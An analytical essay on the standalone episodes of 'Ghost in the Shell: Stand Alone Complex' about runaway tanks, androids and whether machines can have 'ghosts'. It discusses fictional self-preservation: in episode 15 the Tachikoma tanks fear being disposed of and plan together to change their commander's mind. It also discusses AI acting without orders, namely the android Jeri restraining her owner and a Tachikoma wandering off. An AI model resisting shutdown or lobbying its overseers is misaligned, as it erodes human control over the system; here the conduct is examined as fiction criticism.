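# Androids and machine ghosts in the standalone episodes of Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex

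## What are these episodes, and what is a ghost?

*Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex* is a Japanese animated television series that Kenji Kamiyama directed for the studio Production I.G. It adapts Masamune Shirow's manga *Ghost in the Shell*, which first ran from 1989 to 1990. The series follows Section 9, a fictional Japanese security unit that deals with terrorism and cybercrime around 2030. Chief Daisuke Aramaki heads the unit, and Major Motoko Kusanagi leads its field team. The first season's 26 half-hour episodes aired on pay-per-view television in Japan between October 2002 and October 2003. A later over-the-air broadcast attracted younger viewers and more women, according to *Ghost in the Shell*, an official introduction to the series from the manga's publisher, Kodansha.

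Fourteen of the 26 episodes are standalone, and each tells a complete case. The other twelve are "complex" episodes, which advance the season's main plot about the hunt for the Laughing Man, a hacker who once kidnapped the head of a company and then let him go. The background of the title card is green for a standalone episode and blue for a complex one. The first blue card came with episode 4, and Kamiyama told Asahara (2024), in *Kenji Kamiyama on “Ghost in the Shell”*, that he remembered viewers pointing it out to each other online. Episodes 12 to 19 are all standalone, and the last seven are all complex. Standalone episodes can still share a storyline with other episodes. The story of Section 9's talking tanks, for example, starts in episode 12, continues in episode 15 and returns in episode 25, a complex episode.

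Four of the standalone episodes matter most for the question of machine minds:

- Episode 2, "Testation": a battle tank runs out of control during a test.
- Episode 3, "Android and I": androids of one outdated model begin to destroy themselves.
- Episode 12, "Escape From": one of Section 9's own tanks wanders off into the city.
- Episode 15, "Machines Désirantes" (French for "desiring machines"): Kusanagi grows uneasy about how fast those tanks are developing.

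### The vocabulary

A cyberbrain is a human brain with electronics in it. *Cyberbrain*, an entry in Kodansha's guide to the franchise, describes the electronics as micromachines that let the brain connect directly to the net. The owner can search the net, store memories outside the head and share experiences with other people, but hackers can break into the brain.

A cyborg is a human with a human brain and a partly or wholly artificial body. Kusanagi is the extreme case, with a fully prosthetic body since a plane crash at the age of six. Such a conversion is expensive, and Kodansha's *Prosthetic Body* also describes the psychological distress that comes when mind and body no longer match. *Ghost Whispers* (Jones, 2020), a master's thesis on memory and the self in the series, counts Kusanagi as a cyborg because she keeps her organic brain, though Kamiyama never specifies how much of it is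 left.

An android is a manufactured humanoid machine with no human brain. From the outside, an android and Kusanagi could be the same product.

The Tachikomas are Section 9's small, talking, many-legged tanks, run by artificial intelligence. Section 9 regularly merges their memories, a process called parallelization, so that each tank has what all of them have learned. The scriptwriter Yoshiki Sakurai told Macdonald in *Ghost in the Shell*, a staff interview from August 2002, that Shirow designed and named them as the counterpart of the manga's Fuchikomas. The writers used them partly for humor, and Sakurai recalled in Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 3* that a Tachikoma joke was an easy way to reset the tone of a serious scene.

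Kodansha's *Ghost* gives the official definition of a ghost as "Something believed to be unique to humans and which separates them from machines." This definition reports what people in the story's world believe without confirming that they are right. It also doesn't explain what a ghost consists of.

Kodansha then questions the line in the same entry. It describes cyberization as replacing all of a brain's activity with electrical signals, and asks whether a machine, which thinks with those same signals, could house a ghost. The reasoning is roughly that a person whose brain has been converted to electrical signals still has a ghost, so thinking in those signals is no reason to deny one to an artificial intelligence.

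This removes only one objection. A ghost might depend on something else that the cyberized person has and the machine lacks, such as living tissue or a childhood. Kodansha's description of the cyberbrain lends some support to this possibility, because a brain with micromachines in it is still a brain. If the tissue still does part of the thinking, the person and the machine have less in common than the talk of identical signals suggests.

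Jones quotes a firmer definition from the philosopher Mirt Komel, for whom a ghost is "an individual's consciousness that differentiates a human from a robot." On Komel's view, a person whose whole body is replaced with a prosthetic one is still human if the ghost remains. But this definition nearly settles Kodansha's question in advance, because if a ghost is what distinguishes a human from a robot, then a robot with a ghost is either impossible or no longer a robot.

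Jones gives a still looser definition, writing that "ghost" in the franchise suggests both the mind and the soul, and also signifies self-awareness when an AI has one. Self-awareness is the most useful sense for the machine episodes because it gives a viewer something to look for. A viewer can't inspect a tank for a soul, but can notice when it talks about itself, remarks that it differs from the tank next to it, or objects to being switched off, though such talk might still be imitation.

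### Survival, copying and emergence

A viewer who says a machine in the series "has a ghost" could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a human ghost can survive inside a machine. The series treats this as ordinary. Kusanagi has a factory-made body and the human brain she had as a child, and her colleagues treat her as a person without a second thought. The claim would be no stranger in principle if her brain were in a truck, because it requires only that the brain is still there and working.

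In the series, a technology called ghost-dubbing copies a person's ghost into other bodies. In episode 7, "Idolater", Section 9 discovers that the revolutionary leader Marcelo Jarti had died months earlier, after using a ghost-dubbing device to make dozens of cybernetic duplicates of himself. The gangsters who run the ghost-dubbing facility keep releasing duplicates to hide his death from his country. Dozens of bodies cannot share one brain, so there is a doubt about the duplicates that does not arise with Kusanagi. Each may carry Jarti's ghost, or only his memories and manner.

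Only the claim of emergence, that a machine could develop a ghost of its own without a human supplying it, answers Kodansha's question. Evidence for this claim would be a machine that does something that can't be attributed to either its programming or a person behind it.

Different claims about ghosts are easy to confuse because the cases look alike on screen. If a machine with a human brain inside acts as if it wants something, the wanting belongs to the human, so the case is not evidence that machines can want things. A successful copy of a ghost would be more significant, because it would show that a ghost can leave the brain it started in, but it would still not show that a machine can develop one.

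Purposeful behavior alone is also weak evidence of a ghost. In episode 14, "¥€$", Section 9 goes to protect a reclusive billionaire from an assassin, but both sides find that he has been dead for months while a computer program managed his investments. The program did not need a ghost to pass for a living investor.

Of the four episodes, "Testation" is a case of survival, because a dead engineer's brain drives the tank. The other three can tempt a viewer to believe in emergence.

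### Who made what

Junichi Fujisaku wrote "Testation" and Toshiyuki Kawano directed it. Kawano's surname also appears as Kono, for instance in Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 5*. The Criterion Channel's streaming page, *Ghost in the Shell*, lists only Kamiyama for the episode. Sakurai wrote "Android and I". Masayuki Yoshihara directed it and, according to Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 6*, also storyboarded it.

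The series was Sakurai's first work as an anime scriptwriter. Sakurai, who was 25 when "Android and I" first aired, went on to write episodes 12 and 15, which Yoshihara and Kenichi Takeshita directed. Sakurai therefore wrote all three episodes that raise the possibility of emergence.

Sakurai told Macdonald that Shirow read and approved all the scripts for the series and supplied plots for several episodes, but did not say which ones.

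Kamiyama was in charge of them all. Production I.G's *Ghost in the Shell* credits him as both chief director and chief writer, and in 2024 he told Asahara that he had ended up rewriting almost everything himself, from the script to the storyboards. Shotaro Suga, another of the writers, said in Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 2*, an interview about the 2006 sequel film, that the topics came from Kamiyama and the team discussed them at great length. "S.A.C. is all Kamiyama," he said. Sakurai told Full Frontal in 2017 that Kamiyama would rather have people think together than give them orders. These accounts fit together well enough if Kamiyama proposed the ideas, the team discussed them, and he then rewrote the results.

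His claim calls for some caution because he made it more than twenty years after the event, and memories of the production sometimes conflict. Kamiyama told Asahara that the team worked out plots for all the episodes in about two weeks, while Sakurai said in 2002, before the first episode had aired, that the synopses took five months. They may have meant different stages. The phrase "almost everything" also doesn't identify any particular episode.

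The record supports treating Kamiyama as responsible for the finished episodes and for themes that run through the whole season, but not crediting him with inventing a particular scene in "Testation" or "Android and I", which could have begun with Fujisaku, Sakurai or Shirow. There is even less reason to treat a character's opinion about ghosts as Kamiyama's own. Lawrence Person's *DVD Review of Ghost in the Shell* lists Mary Claypool and Marc Handler as writers of the American version, so the exact wording of a line in the English dub may be theirs.

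### What Kamiyama was after

Kamiyama has often spoken about his general aims. Production I.G wanted a television series to build interest while Mamoru Oshii, who had directed the 1995 film *Ghost in the Shell*, spent years on its sequel, *Innocence* (2004). Kamiyama says the better-known candidates turned the job down. Within a week or two of taking it, he had given his staff a concept, "Ghost in the Shell for the living room screen." He wanted a series that people could enjoy even if they had found the manga, with its notes crammed between the panels, too hard to follow.

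Kamiyama was already saying this in 2002, when he told Macdonald that he was aiming at "the masses" and that each episode had to be exciting and fairly easy to follow, though with social criticism in it. He also wanted a warmer cast. Shirow's officers are cynics who might rescue someone and then tell them off, and Kamiyama wanted their sense of justice to show.

The best-known contrast with Oshii comes from Production I.G's *Kenji Kamiyama*, an interview that looks back on the first two seasons. Kamiyama said that Oshii's version no longer had humans in it, while his own "decidedly featured 'humanity.'" He said he had set out to copy Oshii completely and saw only afterward how far he had drifted, though people sometimes take the contrast for his plan. But in 2002 he had told Macdonald that he could not outdo the film or the manga by copying them, so he had taken another approach. It is safer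 to read the contrast as his judgment of the finished series than as evidence of what he planned.

His examples of "humanity" are people, not androids. He had the voice actors play the members of Section 9 as fifteen years younger than in the film, and he tried to make Kusanagi and Aramaki more down-to-earth. He found that the story had turned out to be about hope for humans, but he did not say in this remark whether a machine could share in that hope.

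Oshii did start from an object. In *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time* (Fujimura, 2026), he said the original theme of *Innocence* was whether an abandoned doll might come to house a soul. He described himself as a director who turns inward, while Kamiyama said he felt a responsibility to make something that belongs to the public sphere and that a wide audience can engage with. The two men were working on related questions in the same studio, and Kamiyama's machines appear in half-hour police cases.

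Jones, citing a guidebook to the franchise, notes that Kamiyama also chose to depict a world in which the Puppet Master, the franchise's most famous machine mind, never appeared. In Oshii's 1995 film, this bodiless intelligence born in the network declares itself a life form and asks for political asylum. Without that precedent, Kamiyama's characters have to judge a tank or an android by what it does.

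## Is the runaway tank a machine with a ghost?

"Testation" begins when a heavy, multi-legged prototype tank runs out of control at a weapons test, destroys two other prototypes and breaks out of the site, according to the streaming guide Plex. Whoever is driving it has used the recognition code of its designer, Takeshi Kago, who died a week earlier.

According to Apple TV's synopsis, no terrorist group has claimed the theft, and the military refuses to get involved unless terrorism is the motive. The case goes to Section 9 more or less by default, and the unit pursues the tank with its own much smaller ones, the Tachikomas, while the prototype walks toward the city of Niihama. Saito, the unit's sniper, uses a satellite to aim at the tank from a distance, but the tank can link to the same satellite, and his attempt to stop it fails.

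Meanwhile two other members of the team, the former police detective Togusa and the information specialist Ishikawa, question Toshio Ooba, who designed the tank with Kago. Togusa presses Ooba until he admits that he linked Kago's brain to the tank's artificial intelligence after Kago died, and that Kago is now driving the tank.

Ooba also suggests a motive. Kago had serious medical problems, but his parents refused him an artificial body or even a cyberbrain on religious grounds. The tank is heading for their house, so he seems to be going there for revenge.

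Section 9 fails to stop the tank before it arrives and has to fight it there. The team disables it, and Kusanagi burns out Kago's brain. A split second before she does, too late to change anything, she discovers that he only wanted to show his parents his new steel body.

### Whose ghost is in the tank?

The case for a ghost in the tank is short:

1. A person's ghost goes with the person's brain.
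2. Kago's brain is in the tank, and it is working.
3. So the tank carries Kago's ghost.

The idea that a ghost goes with the brain has good support in the series. Komel, the philosopher whom Jones quotes, calls the cyberbrain "the locus of the ghost." Viewers had also just seen an example in episode 1. Japan's foreign minister likes to have his brain moved into robot geishas when he is out enjoying himself, as the fan wiki All the Tropes describes, and during one of these swaps kidnappers put his brain in a box and steal his body. A foreign agent's brain then goes into the minister's body. When Togusa works this out, Section 9 treats the man as the agent rather than the minister and stops him from leaving the country.

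By the same rule, Kago is a cyborg like Kusanagi, except that his artificial body looks like a tank instead of a woman. The novelist Eleanor Arnason, in an essay for Strange Horizons, says the theory in the series' world is that cyborgs have ghosts and machines don't. She places Kago on a continuum that runs from the Tachikomas, through Kusanagi and her team, to the nearly unmodified Togusa and Aramaki. So the tank has a ghost only in the sense that Kusanagi's body has one, because Kago's ghost survived in it rather than emerging from the machine.

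The word "died" is the weak point in the case for the tank having Kago's ghost. A dead brain could not drive anything, so only his body must have died, with Ooba either keeping the brain alive or reviving it. Arnason remembers the character as "a dying man who has his brain transferred into a war machine," which would make his case very close to Kusanagi's operation after the plane crash. In the episode, though, Ooba links the brain to the tank after Kago's death. If the brain stopped working before then, a skeptic could ask whether the same ghost came back.

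The tank's behavior can't fully settle whether it is Kago. It goes to the right house, which suggests that Kago's memories are intact, but a tank with a good copy of those memories would find the house just as well. The better reason to think it is Kago is that his brain is inside the tank. That reason depends on the idea that a ghost goes with its brain, which two other episodes in the season give more cause to doubt.

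### Copies, and a brain in a box

The ghost-dubbed duplicates of Marcelo Jarti, the dead revolutionary of episode 7, may carry his ghost. If they do, a ghost can exist outside its original brain.

Neither answer weakens the argument about Kago much. That argument relies only on the claim that a person's ghost is present wherever their working brain is. Jarti's duplicates are a problem only for the stronger claim that a ghost can't be anywhere else.

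Ghost-dubbing is illegal in the series because the original person suffers severe brain damage and eventually dies, according to All the Tropes. The simpler explanation for the damage is that the device harms the brain tissue and the ghost suffers because it depends on that tissue. On that explanation, ghost-dubbing supports the link between ghost and brain. It would threaten the argument if the ghost instead drained out of the brain as the machine copied it. A living brain would then have little or no ghost left for a time, and finding a working brain in a tank would no longer guarantee a ghost.

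Section 9's conduct in the Jarti case doesn't help decide whether his duplicates have ghosts. After capturing the facility, the team deliberately lets a new duplicate go, because Jarti is a national hero and his absence would upset the international balance. The duplicate only has to pass for him in public, so the team doesn't need to settle whether it has a ghost.

Identity is also harder to settle for Jarti than for Kago. If two duplicates walk out of the facility on the same day, they can't both be Jarti, since they are plainly not the same person, and neither has a better claim than the other. Kago's case doesn't raise this problem because Ooba put Kago's one brain in one tank.

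The other test comes from episode 12, in which a stray Tachikoma finds a cyberbrain for sale in a market and brings it back to Section 9. The brain has no body, yet it contains a ghost. A technician who links to it gets lost inside, and Kusanagi goes in to find him. He is watching a film with no beginning or end. The film moves her to tears too, and she argues about it with the man showing it. The brain belonged to a stubborn film director with a cult following.

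The director's ghost has only a brain to live in, which is good evidence that Kago's ghost did not need the tank to exist. The tank let Kago go somewhere and be seen, whereas the director can act only on people who come to him.

But the director also has an audience. TV Tropes, another fan wiki, describes a crowd inside the brain who find the film so good that they have chosen to stay. Kusanagi agrees that the film is good but thinks it is harmful because nothing in it is real. If the audience members are real people, their ghosts seem to have settled in someone else's brain, and it matters what has happened to their own brains.

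The technician is the easiest to explain. His brain is alive in the laboratory and connected to the director's, so he may be no more absent from his own head than someone absorbed in an ordinary film. The other viewers could be in the same position, or the director's brain could be imagining them. A ghost would have outlived its brain only if a viewer's own brain is dead and the viewer is still watching. Jones allows for something like this, writing that cyberbrain technology can transmit memories and "potentially even ghosts." The director's ghost is clearly in his own brain, but "potentially" seems right for his audience, who could be any of these things.

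### What the tank's AI does

Ooba left the tank's artificial intelligence in place and linked Kago's brain to it, so either could have influenced what the tank did. This complicates the argument so far, which has treated the tank as Kago's body.

Kago surely chose the destination, since a tank's AI has no reason to visit that particular house and he has an obvious one. But the AI most likely handled the legs and probably much of the fighting. Jones points out that Kusanagi, after her conversion at the age of six, had little control over her hands and feet and had to relearn how to walk, talk and write. Only a week after Kago's death, the tank walks on more legs than he was used to and beats two other tanks and a sniper. Having designed the tank must have helped him, but it wouldn't have taught him to walk in it.

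This makes it harder to say who did what. When the tank destroyed the other two prototypes, Kago may have wanted them out of the way. He may equally have wanted only to leave, and the AI treated two armed tanks nearby as targets because it was built to fight. It is also unclear whether Kago chose to use the satellite link that defeated Saito, since any tank with that equipment might have used it automatically. Kago had complete control in effect, because the tank did what he wanted, but the tank may still have carried out the actions by itself, as a horse does under a rider.

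People and software don't always work together smoothly in this series. TV Tropes lists, among the show's faulty programs, a sniping aid that tried to compensate for Saito's natural skill. When a person and a program share control, the result can differ slightly from what the person intended. If that happened to Kago, he may not have intended some of the violence that made him look vengeful.

None of this gives the AI a ghost. Its designers built it to have steady legs and good aim, and Kago's wishes explain everything else the tank does.

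The AI could still have a ghost, since nobody watching could have told any wish the AI had from Kago's. The Tachikomas chasing the tank are better candidates for a machine with a mind of its own. Batou, Kusanagi's second-in-command in the field, gives one of them natural oil, a gift that All the Tropes connects to that Tachikoma's solo outing ten episodes later.

### What did Kago want?

Section 9 has to work out who is driving the tank, and then why. The driver is hard to identify because the tank appears to have been hijacked, and even the Criterion Channel's description of the episode attributes its behavior to a hacker. Ooba's confession reveals who is driving, along with a grievance that makes the motive seem obvious.

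The tank's route is very weak evidence of revenge, because a son would go to his parents' house whether he wanted to kill them or to show them something. If the route is equally likely under both motives, it gives no reason to favor either one. It does show that his parents matter to him.

So the case for revenge rests on the grievance and the weapon. The grievance is real, but it explains the gentler motive just as well, since Kago now has what his parents refused him and can show it to them. As for the weapon, he designed tanks, and a tank was the body that he and Ooba had. If he had designed delivery robots and arrived at his parents' door in one, nobody would have sent a sniper, and the same trip would have looked odd and sad.

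The violence on the way is stronger evidence, because one doesn't expect it from a man paying a visit, even if the AI was partly responsible. But he could hardly have asked for permission, and once he had broken out, people were trying to stop him. He would have had to fight his way to the house whatever he meant to do there.

Kusanagi had good reason to act as she did. A battle tank was at a family's home, Kago had a plausible motive for murder, and she had no time to spare. Waiting to see whether the tank opened fire would have been the best test of his intentions, but two people could have died.

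What Kusanagi learns at the end is better evidence than anything the team had before, because it apparently comes from contact with Kago's brain and not from watching the tank. It also makes her action look worse, so she has no motive to invent it, and it fits the rest of his story. The natural reading of the ending is that Kago was proud, or wanted his parents to be, and that Section 9 killed him over a misunderstanding.

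The ending leaves some doubt about the son's motive. Kusanagi has only a fraction of a second of contact with his mind to go on, and by the time she understands it she has destroyed the only thing she could have checked it against. Her discovery that he wanted to show his parents his steel body counts strongly against a plan to kill them, but it doesn't prove that he had forgiven them. They had kept him from getting a new body in life, so he could easily have meant to both boast and accuse them.

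It is also unclear whether Kago's parents would have seen the tank as their son. According to All the Tropes, some major religions in the series have come to accept cyberization, but some religious groups refuse it because they believe it destroys a person's humanity. If Kago's parents held that belief, they would reject the reason for calling the tank their son, which is that he goes where his brain goes. They might have seen only a machine, however long he stood in front of the house.

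Kinutani's manga version, *Ghost in the Shell Stand Alone Complex, Volume 2* (2011), spends 290 pages on a story that takes less than half an hour on television. TV Tropes reports that some of the longer scenes give Kago and his parents more of a past. Hough, in *SF Manga 101*, likes the slower pace of Kinutani's adaptations because it leaves time for emotion. But Kevin Cormack (2024), in *Ghost in the Shell - Where to Start and What's Worth Watching (and Reading)*, compares the volumes to storyboards with the script added and finds very little new insight in them. Kinutani drew his version years after the broadcast, so although scenes found only in the manga can enrich the story, they can't establish what Kago meant in Kamiyama's version.

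Section 9 got Kago's motive wrong until Kusanagi reached his brain, even though he was human, the team knew his name and history, and his closest colleague was in the room answering questions. An android has no human brain to reach, so an investigator who wants to know why it did something has only its behavior and its program to go on.

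## Does the android Jeri act on her own?

"Android and I" opens with apparent suicides. One woman throws herself off a skyscraper and another drowns herself in a river, according to *Anime*, Vandemar's review of the first DVD. Both are androids of the same obsolete model, the GA07-JL, which fans call the Jeri.

Section 9 goes to the manufacturer, Genesis Androids. Aramaki questions the plant manager, who half-jokes that the Jeris have grown despondent about being obsolete. Meanwhile, Kusanagi and a Tachikoma secretly hack the plant's database and find that someone has put a virus into the mainframe, probably an owner who sent his own Jeri in for refurbishing. The virus then infected other Jeris that came in for maintenance and made them destroy themselves.

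The team identifies Marshall McLachlan, the Canadian ambassador's son, by process of elimination. He is on the run with his Jeri. At his home, Batou and Togusa find reels of film, including *Breathless* and *Alphaville* by the French director Jean-Luc Godard.

The embassy revokes McLachlan's diplomatic immunity, and Section 9 corners the couple. He is armed, and TV Tropes describes him as willing to die to keep them from being captured. Jeri disarms him and traps him in an armlock. He asks what she is doing and whether she is crazy. She says she supposes she is, and that she doesn't want to go with him. "I don't want to be in love with you anymore," she says, then adds, "I'm sorry. I really did love you."

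Batou and Kusanagi discuss the case in a bar. Batou wonders why the android went crazy, and Kusanagi guesses that she did it to protect McLachlan. Togusa goes home, where his wife is watching an old film. He rewinds it and hears the couple's lines, word for word. He asks his wife whether any more lines follow, and she says no.

Rob Lineberger (2004), reviewing the first DVD for DVD Verdict, calls this finale "double-layered," a touching conclusion followed by a twist that changes how the viewer sees it. At the arrest, Jeri seems to have broken free of her owner. The film then makes it look as if she was only performing, but Togusa's question raises the possibility that some of it was not a performance.

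### Why people kept an outdated android

According to Torn Branches (2016), a viewer's blog, the Jeri was outdated even when it was new, but had a small following because of its good looks and "cute" personality. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki, a fan site, attributes the following to how easily owners could modify a Jeri to their own specifications. Lineberger writes that customers could reprogram one into a perfect mate or a sex surrogate.

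Because owners modify their Jeris, two that left the factory alike could have little in common a few years later. There is therefore no standard Jeri behavior to compare McLachlan's android with, which makes it hard to say what would count as unprogrammed. An act that Genesis never planned might still come from something McLachlan added, and he may not have understood everything his additions would do.

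### Which words come from the film?

The case for Jeri's independence depends on which of her lines go beyond the film's dialogue. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki gives the dialogue of the arrest but does not mark where it stops matching the film.

Jeri's refusal is almost certainly borrowed from Godard's *Breathless* (1960). In the film, a car thief named Michel Poiccard has killed a policeman and wants to escape to Italy with his American girlfriend, Patricia Franchini. She reports him to the police and then tells him so. When he asks whether she is crazy, she says she no longer wants to go away with him and doesn't want to be in love with him. Jeri's answer to McLachlan follows the same course.

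The apology almost certainly isn't in the film. Togusa would have no reason to ask about further lines unless he had heard some, and the apology is what Jeri says after the refusal. This is an inference from his question, but it is hard to see what else he could mean.

TV Tropes reports both that Togusa asks where the "extra lines" are and that there were none because Jeri had repeated the film verbatim. These claims seem to conflict, since he would have had no extra lines to look for if she had added nothing. The account makes sense if she followed the film as far as the refusal and then added lines that aren't in it.

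Comparing the apology with *Breathless* can't settle the question, because the film in Togusa's living room isn't quite Godard's. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki says its subtitles are close to the original but don't match it exactly, and suggests that it may be a similar film from a parallel universe. Its dialogue also appears to end sooner. In Godard's film, Patricia goes on to reason that since she can be mean to Michel, she must not be in love with him. Jeri has just been about as mean to McLachlan as she could be, and she draws the opposite conclusion. If Sakurai had Patricia's speech in mind when he wrote the episode, the apology contradicts the part as well as adding to it.

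The performance had also been going on for some time before the apology departed from it. Jeri has a haircut like Patricia's and wears similar outfits. The Wiki points out that more of the couple's conversation matches the film than Togusa knew, since he was there only for the arrest.

### Explaining what she did

Jeri may have been reciting lines from the film that Togusa hears. This would explain her refusal and most of her conversation. It would even explain why she turned on McLachlan, because Patricia also betrays Michel in the film.

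The idea that Jeri is only playing Patricia doesn't explain the apology, and it fits the armlock badly. In *Breathless*, Patricia phones the police, who shoot Michel dead in the street. A machine repeating her part should have left its lover to be shot, but Jeri takes his weapon and holds him until the police arrest him alive.

Recitation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because McLachlan recites too. When he asks whether Jeri is crazy, he is quoting Michel, yet no one concludes that he isn't upset, let alone that he has no ghost. People often break up using words from films. Jeri could have meant Patricia's words and used them because they were the ones she knew for leaving a man.

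Her fluency is poor evidence either way. Batou remarks during the arrest that this supposedly outdated machine talks better than the ones at Section 9. In the Wiki's version, he says this after her refusal and before her apology, so he is impressed by film dialogue, which a recording could deliver just as well.

In his 2026 conversation with Oshii, which Fujimura wrote up, Kamiyama said that a tool gives identical results for identical input. He wanted an AI to "articulate something we could not have anticipated," as the Puppet Master does when it asks for asylum. He was speaking of present-day AI, not Jeri, but his description of a tool suits her recital, and by his standard nothing she says before the apology would be remarkable.

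McLachlan's modifications could explain how Jeri got the part, which recitation alone does not. They might also explain the apology. He loved *Breathless* enough to live as if he were in it, and he could have wanted a Patricia who was sorry and written her an extra line. Or he may have written nothing, and Jeri might have combined stock phrases when the script ended. A model that people bought as a mate would surely come with ways to say "I'm sorry" and "I love you."

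The other reel at McLachlan's home is *Alphaville* (1965), about a secret agent in a city ruled by a computer, where people have lost the word "love." It ends with a woman from the city managing to say "I love you." If McLachlan also used that film, Jeri's last words could be a paraphrase of its ending, so their absence from the first film doesn't show that the android made them up.

His modifications don't explain why he would arrange his own capture. He may have wanted the betrayal, since he chose a story in which the woman gives the man away. But he was trying to escape, and he could easily have rewritten his android to leave the betrayal out. His shock at the armlock doesn't settle the question, because he expresses it in Michel's words. More likely, he gave her Patricia's character without thinking through that a faithful copy of her would betray him.

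The virus is the least convincing cause. The Criterion Channel's description connects it only with the mass suicides, and the virus makes androids destroy themselves, whereas Jeri carefully restrains someone else and apologizes to him. If McLachlan wrote the virus to leave her the only one of her model, he also had good reason to make her immune. She may still have carried it, since McLachlan probably got it into the plant by sending her in for refurbishing, and an infected android might do other strange things.

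The remaining explanation is that Jeri chose to act. If she didn't want McLachlan to die, and saw that he would if he kept fighting, the armlock was sensible. The apology also makes sense if she ended the relationship to save him, using the only words she had for ending one, and didn't want him to believe them entirely. This is roughly Kusanagi's guess that Jeri acted to protect him. It explains the timing, the lack of injury and the extra line together, while the other explanations need a separate reason for each.

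But Kusanagi makes her guess over drinks after the event. According to the Wiki, she then starts to reminisce about her own past, so she may be projecting some of her own feelings onto the android. To accept her guess, one also has to suppose that a machine can care what happens to a man, and nothing in the episode explains how this Jeri came to care or whether the Jeris in the river could have done the same. A manufacturer might well install a rule against letting the owner come to harm, which would produce the same armlock without any caring.

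The Japanese title translates as "A Modest Rebellion." It could refer to the ambassador's son, but it suits Jeri better, and it suggests that the people who made the episode thought of her as acting on her own. Togusa's question suggests the same, since its only purpose in the story is to make the apology stand out. The storytelling therefore favors the view that Jeri chose to act, but the evidence from her behavior is only one armlock and a sentence or two. Modification with some recitation can explain both, if we assume a line of code that the episode doesn't show. Someone could search Jeri's memory for the apology, but the episode ends with Togusa and his wife and doesn't show anyone doing so.

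Oshii's *Innocence*, which grew out of his question about a doll and a soul, also starts with androids that destroy themselves. The Dallas Observer describes them as sex robots that kill their owners first. According to Movie Mistakes, their ghosts were copied from captive children, so their souls have a human source, while "Android and I" never identifies a human source for Jeri's last words.

### Does McLachlan love her?

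McLachlan considers his Jeri a real person. Vandemar takes the romance at face value and calls the episode "very profound" on the meaning of love. The plot gives this reading some support, since McLachlan leaves an ambassador's household to run away with her and seems ready to die on the way.

His reason for the virus is less attractive, and less certain than many summaries suggest. Torn Branches states as fact that he killed off the other Jeris to make his own unique. According to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki, this is Kusanagi's opinion, while Batou thinks the case was extortion. Kusanagi's explanation is better, because a blackmailer would want the company's money and would have no need to go on the run with an android dressed as Patricia.

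If she is right, McLachlan's plan conflicts with his belief that Jeri is a person. Someone in love with one of two identical twins doesn't need the other twin dead. Jeri's history with McLachlan already set her apart from the other androids of her model, and destroying them only made her rare, which is what a collector wants. If the others were people too, he committed mass murder for a romantic gesture. Even if they were only machines, other owners had kept them for years out of affection, which he should have understood better than most.

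Torn Branches says of whether the relationship was domestic abuse, "It sure looked like it to me." The evidence is mostly in the role Jeri plays. McLachlan seems to have chosen her hairstyle, her clothes and what she says, and he could do this because he owned a product marketed on letting its owner make those choices. If she speaks only the lines he has given her, she can't easily tell him that she is unhappy.

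The episode leaves open whether Jeri is a person, so there may be no victim to abuse. But McLachlan can't use that defense, because he believes she is a person and scripts her anyway. Even if he is wrong about her, his own beliefs imply that he is controlling someone. He may still love her, since people do try to control those they love, but the scripting makes the romantic reading hard to accept in full.

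Carlo Santos, reviewing the first DVD for Anime News Network, sees the runaway hacker as "a bleak warning" about machines that become too close to human. The blog Torn Branches instead expresses concern about how humans would treat an AI with real awareness and emotional depth. The events of the story support this concern, because a human does nearly all the harm, androids suffer nearly all of it, and the most humanlike machine stops a gunfight.

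Sakurai remained interested in the subject. Anime Diet introduced its 2014 interview with him by promising his thoughts on why *Her* (2013), a film about a man in love with an operating system, was "so unoriginal." "Android and I" had first aired eleven years before *Her*.

In a 2014 MetaFilter discussion of the episode, a viewer observed that as the android departs from her programming, McLachlan gives up his own autonomy to "the cultural programming of cinema." His name supports this reading, since it is a thinly disguised reference to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who argued that media reshape the people who use them, whatever the content. Sakurai had studied media at university.

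McLachlan chose the film and could have stopped quoting it at any time. But Michel, the character he chose to imitate, is himself imitating Humphrey Bogart, and he dies in the street. McLachlan had followed the part as far as an armed standoff with the police when Jeri took his weapon away.

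## How do identical robots become individuals?

McLachlan apparently wanted his Jeri to be the only one of her kind. Section 9 wants its Tachikomas to be interchangeable, so it merges their memories. In "Escape From," one Tachikoma behaves unlike the rest, switching itself on early in the morning and leaving its hangar without orders.

This Tachikoma is Batou's favorite. He prefers to take it on assignments and gives it natural oil, while the others run on synthetic. In the city it meets Miki, a young girl, and decides to help her find her lost dog. Miki puts a dog collar on the tank, and the search is mostly cheerful. But according to Klotz in *The Ghost In The Shell S.A.C. Episode*, she already knows that her dog is dead. Her parents told her it ran away, and she went along with the story to put off her grief a little longer. The Tachikoma tries to understand death and sadness. It then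 goes home with the film director's brain, and technicians run extensive tests to find out why it left.

Klotz thinks the tank ran away because it realized it was sentient. The cause may be more mundane, because the natural oil dissolved some of the proteins in the chip that runs the tank's AI. That damage could explain why the tank woke up and wandered off. It explains the rest of the day less well, because a fault is unlikely to make a machine patient with a child. But Tachikomas are already talkative and curious, so this one may have behaved as usual once it was out in the city.

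Three episodes later, in "Machines Désirantes", all the Tachikomas fear for their survival. The title comes from *Anti-Oedipus*, in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari describe desire as something that connected "machines" produce, rather than a lack inside a person. According to Plex's *SA* entry, Section 9 has tested a new sniping device and found it flawed. While the team discusses what to do with it, the Tachikomas begin to worry that they could be the next to go. They have also noticed a slight change in Kusanagi's manner, as Production I.G's *Episode 15* describes, and they conclude that Section 9 will dispose of them. They discuss life, ghosts, AI and their own purpose at length, and plan how to win Kusanagi over.

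The tanks have guessed Kusanagi's intentions correctly. She thinks their AI is developing too fast and doubts that it is safe to take them into battle. Her worry is reasonable for a commander, because a tank that thinks of itself as an individual has more to lose and might hesitate. If all the other tanks hold its memories, Section 9 can lose a tank in a fight without losing much of what it knew. The tanks' plan to change her mind can only worsen her worry, since guessing her intentions and working together to influence her show the kind of development that troubled her.

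Kusanagi tells Batou that Section 9 will disarm the Tachikomas and ship them back to the laboratory for analysis. Batou is unhappy but complies. Plex's *SA* entry for the following episode refers to the tank Batou has lost as his "pet." Togusa is less sentimental. When he says the Tachikomas are just machines, they accuse him of bigotry.

The tanks also argue about which of them met Miki, since they all remember meeting her. Then Batou calls for his Tachikoma, and only one raises its hand. As it leaves with him, it remarks with quiet surprise that it must have been the one that met her.

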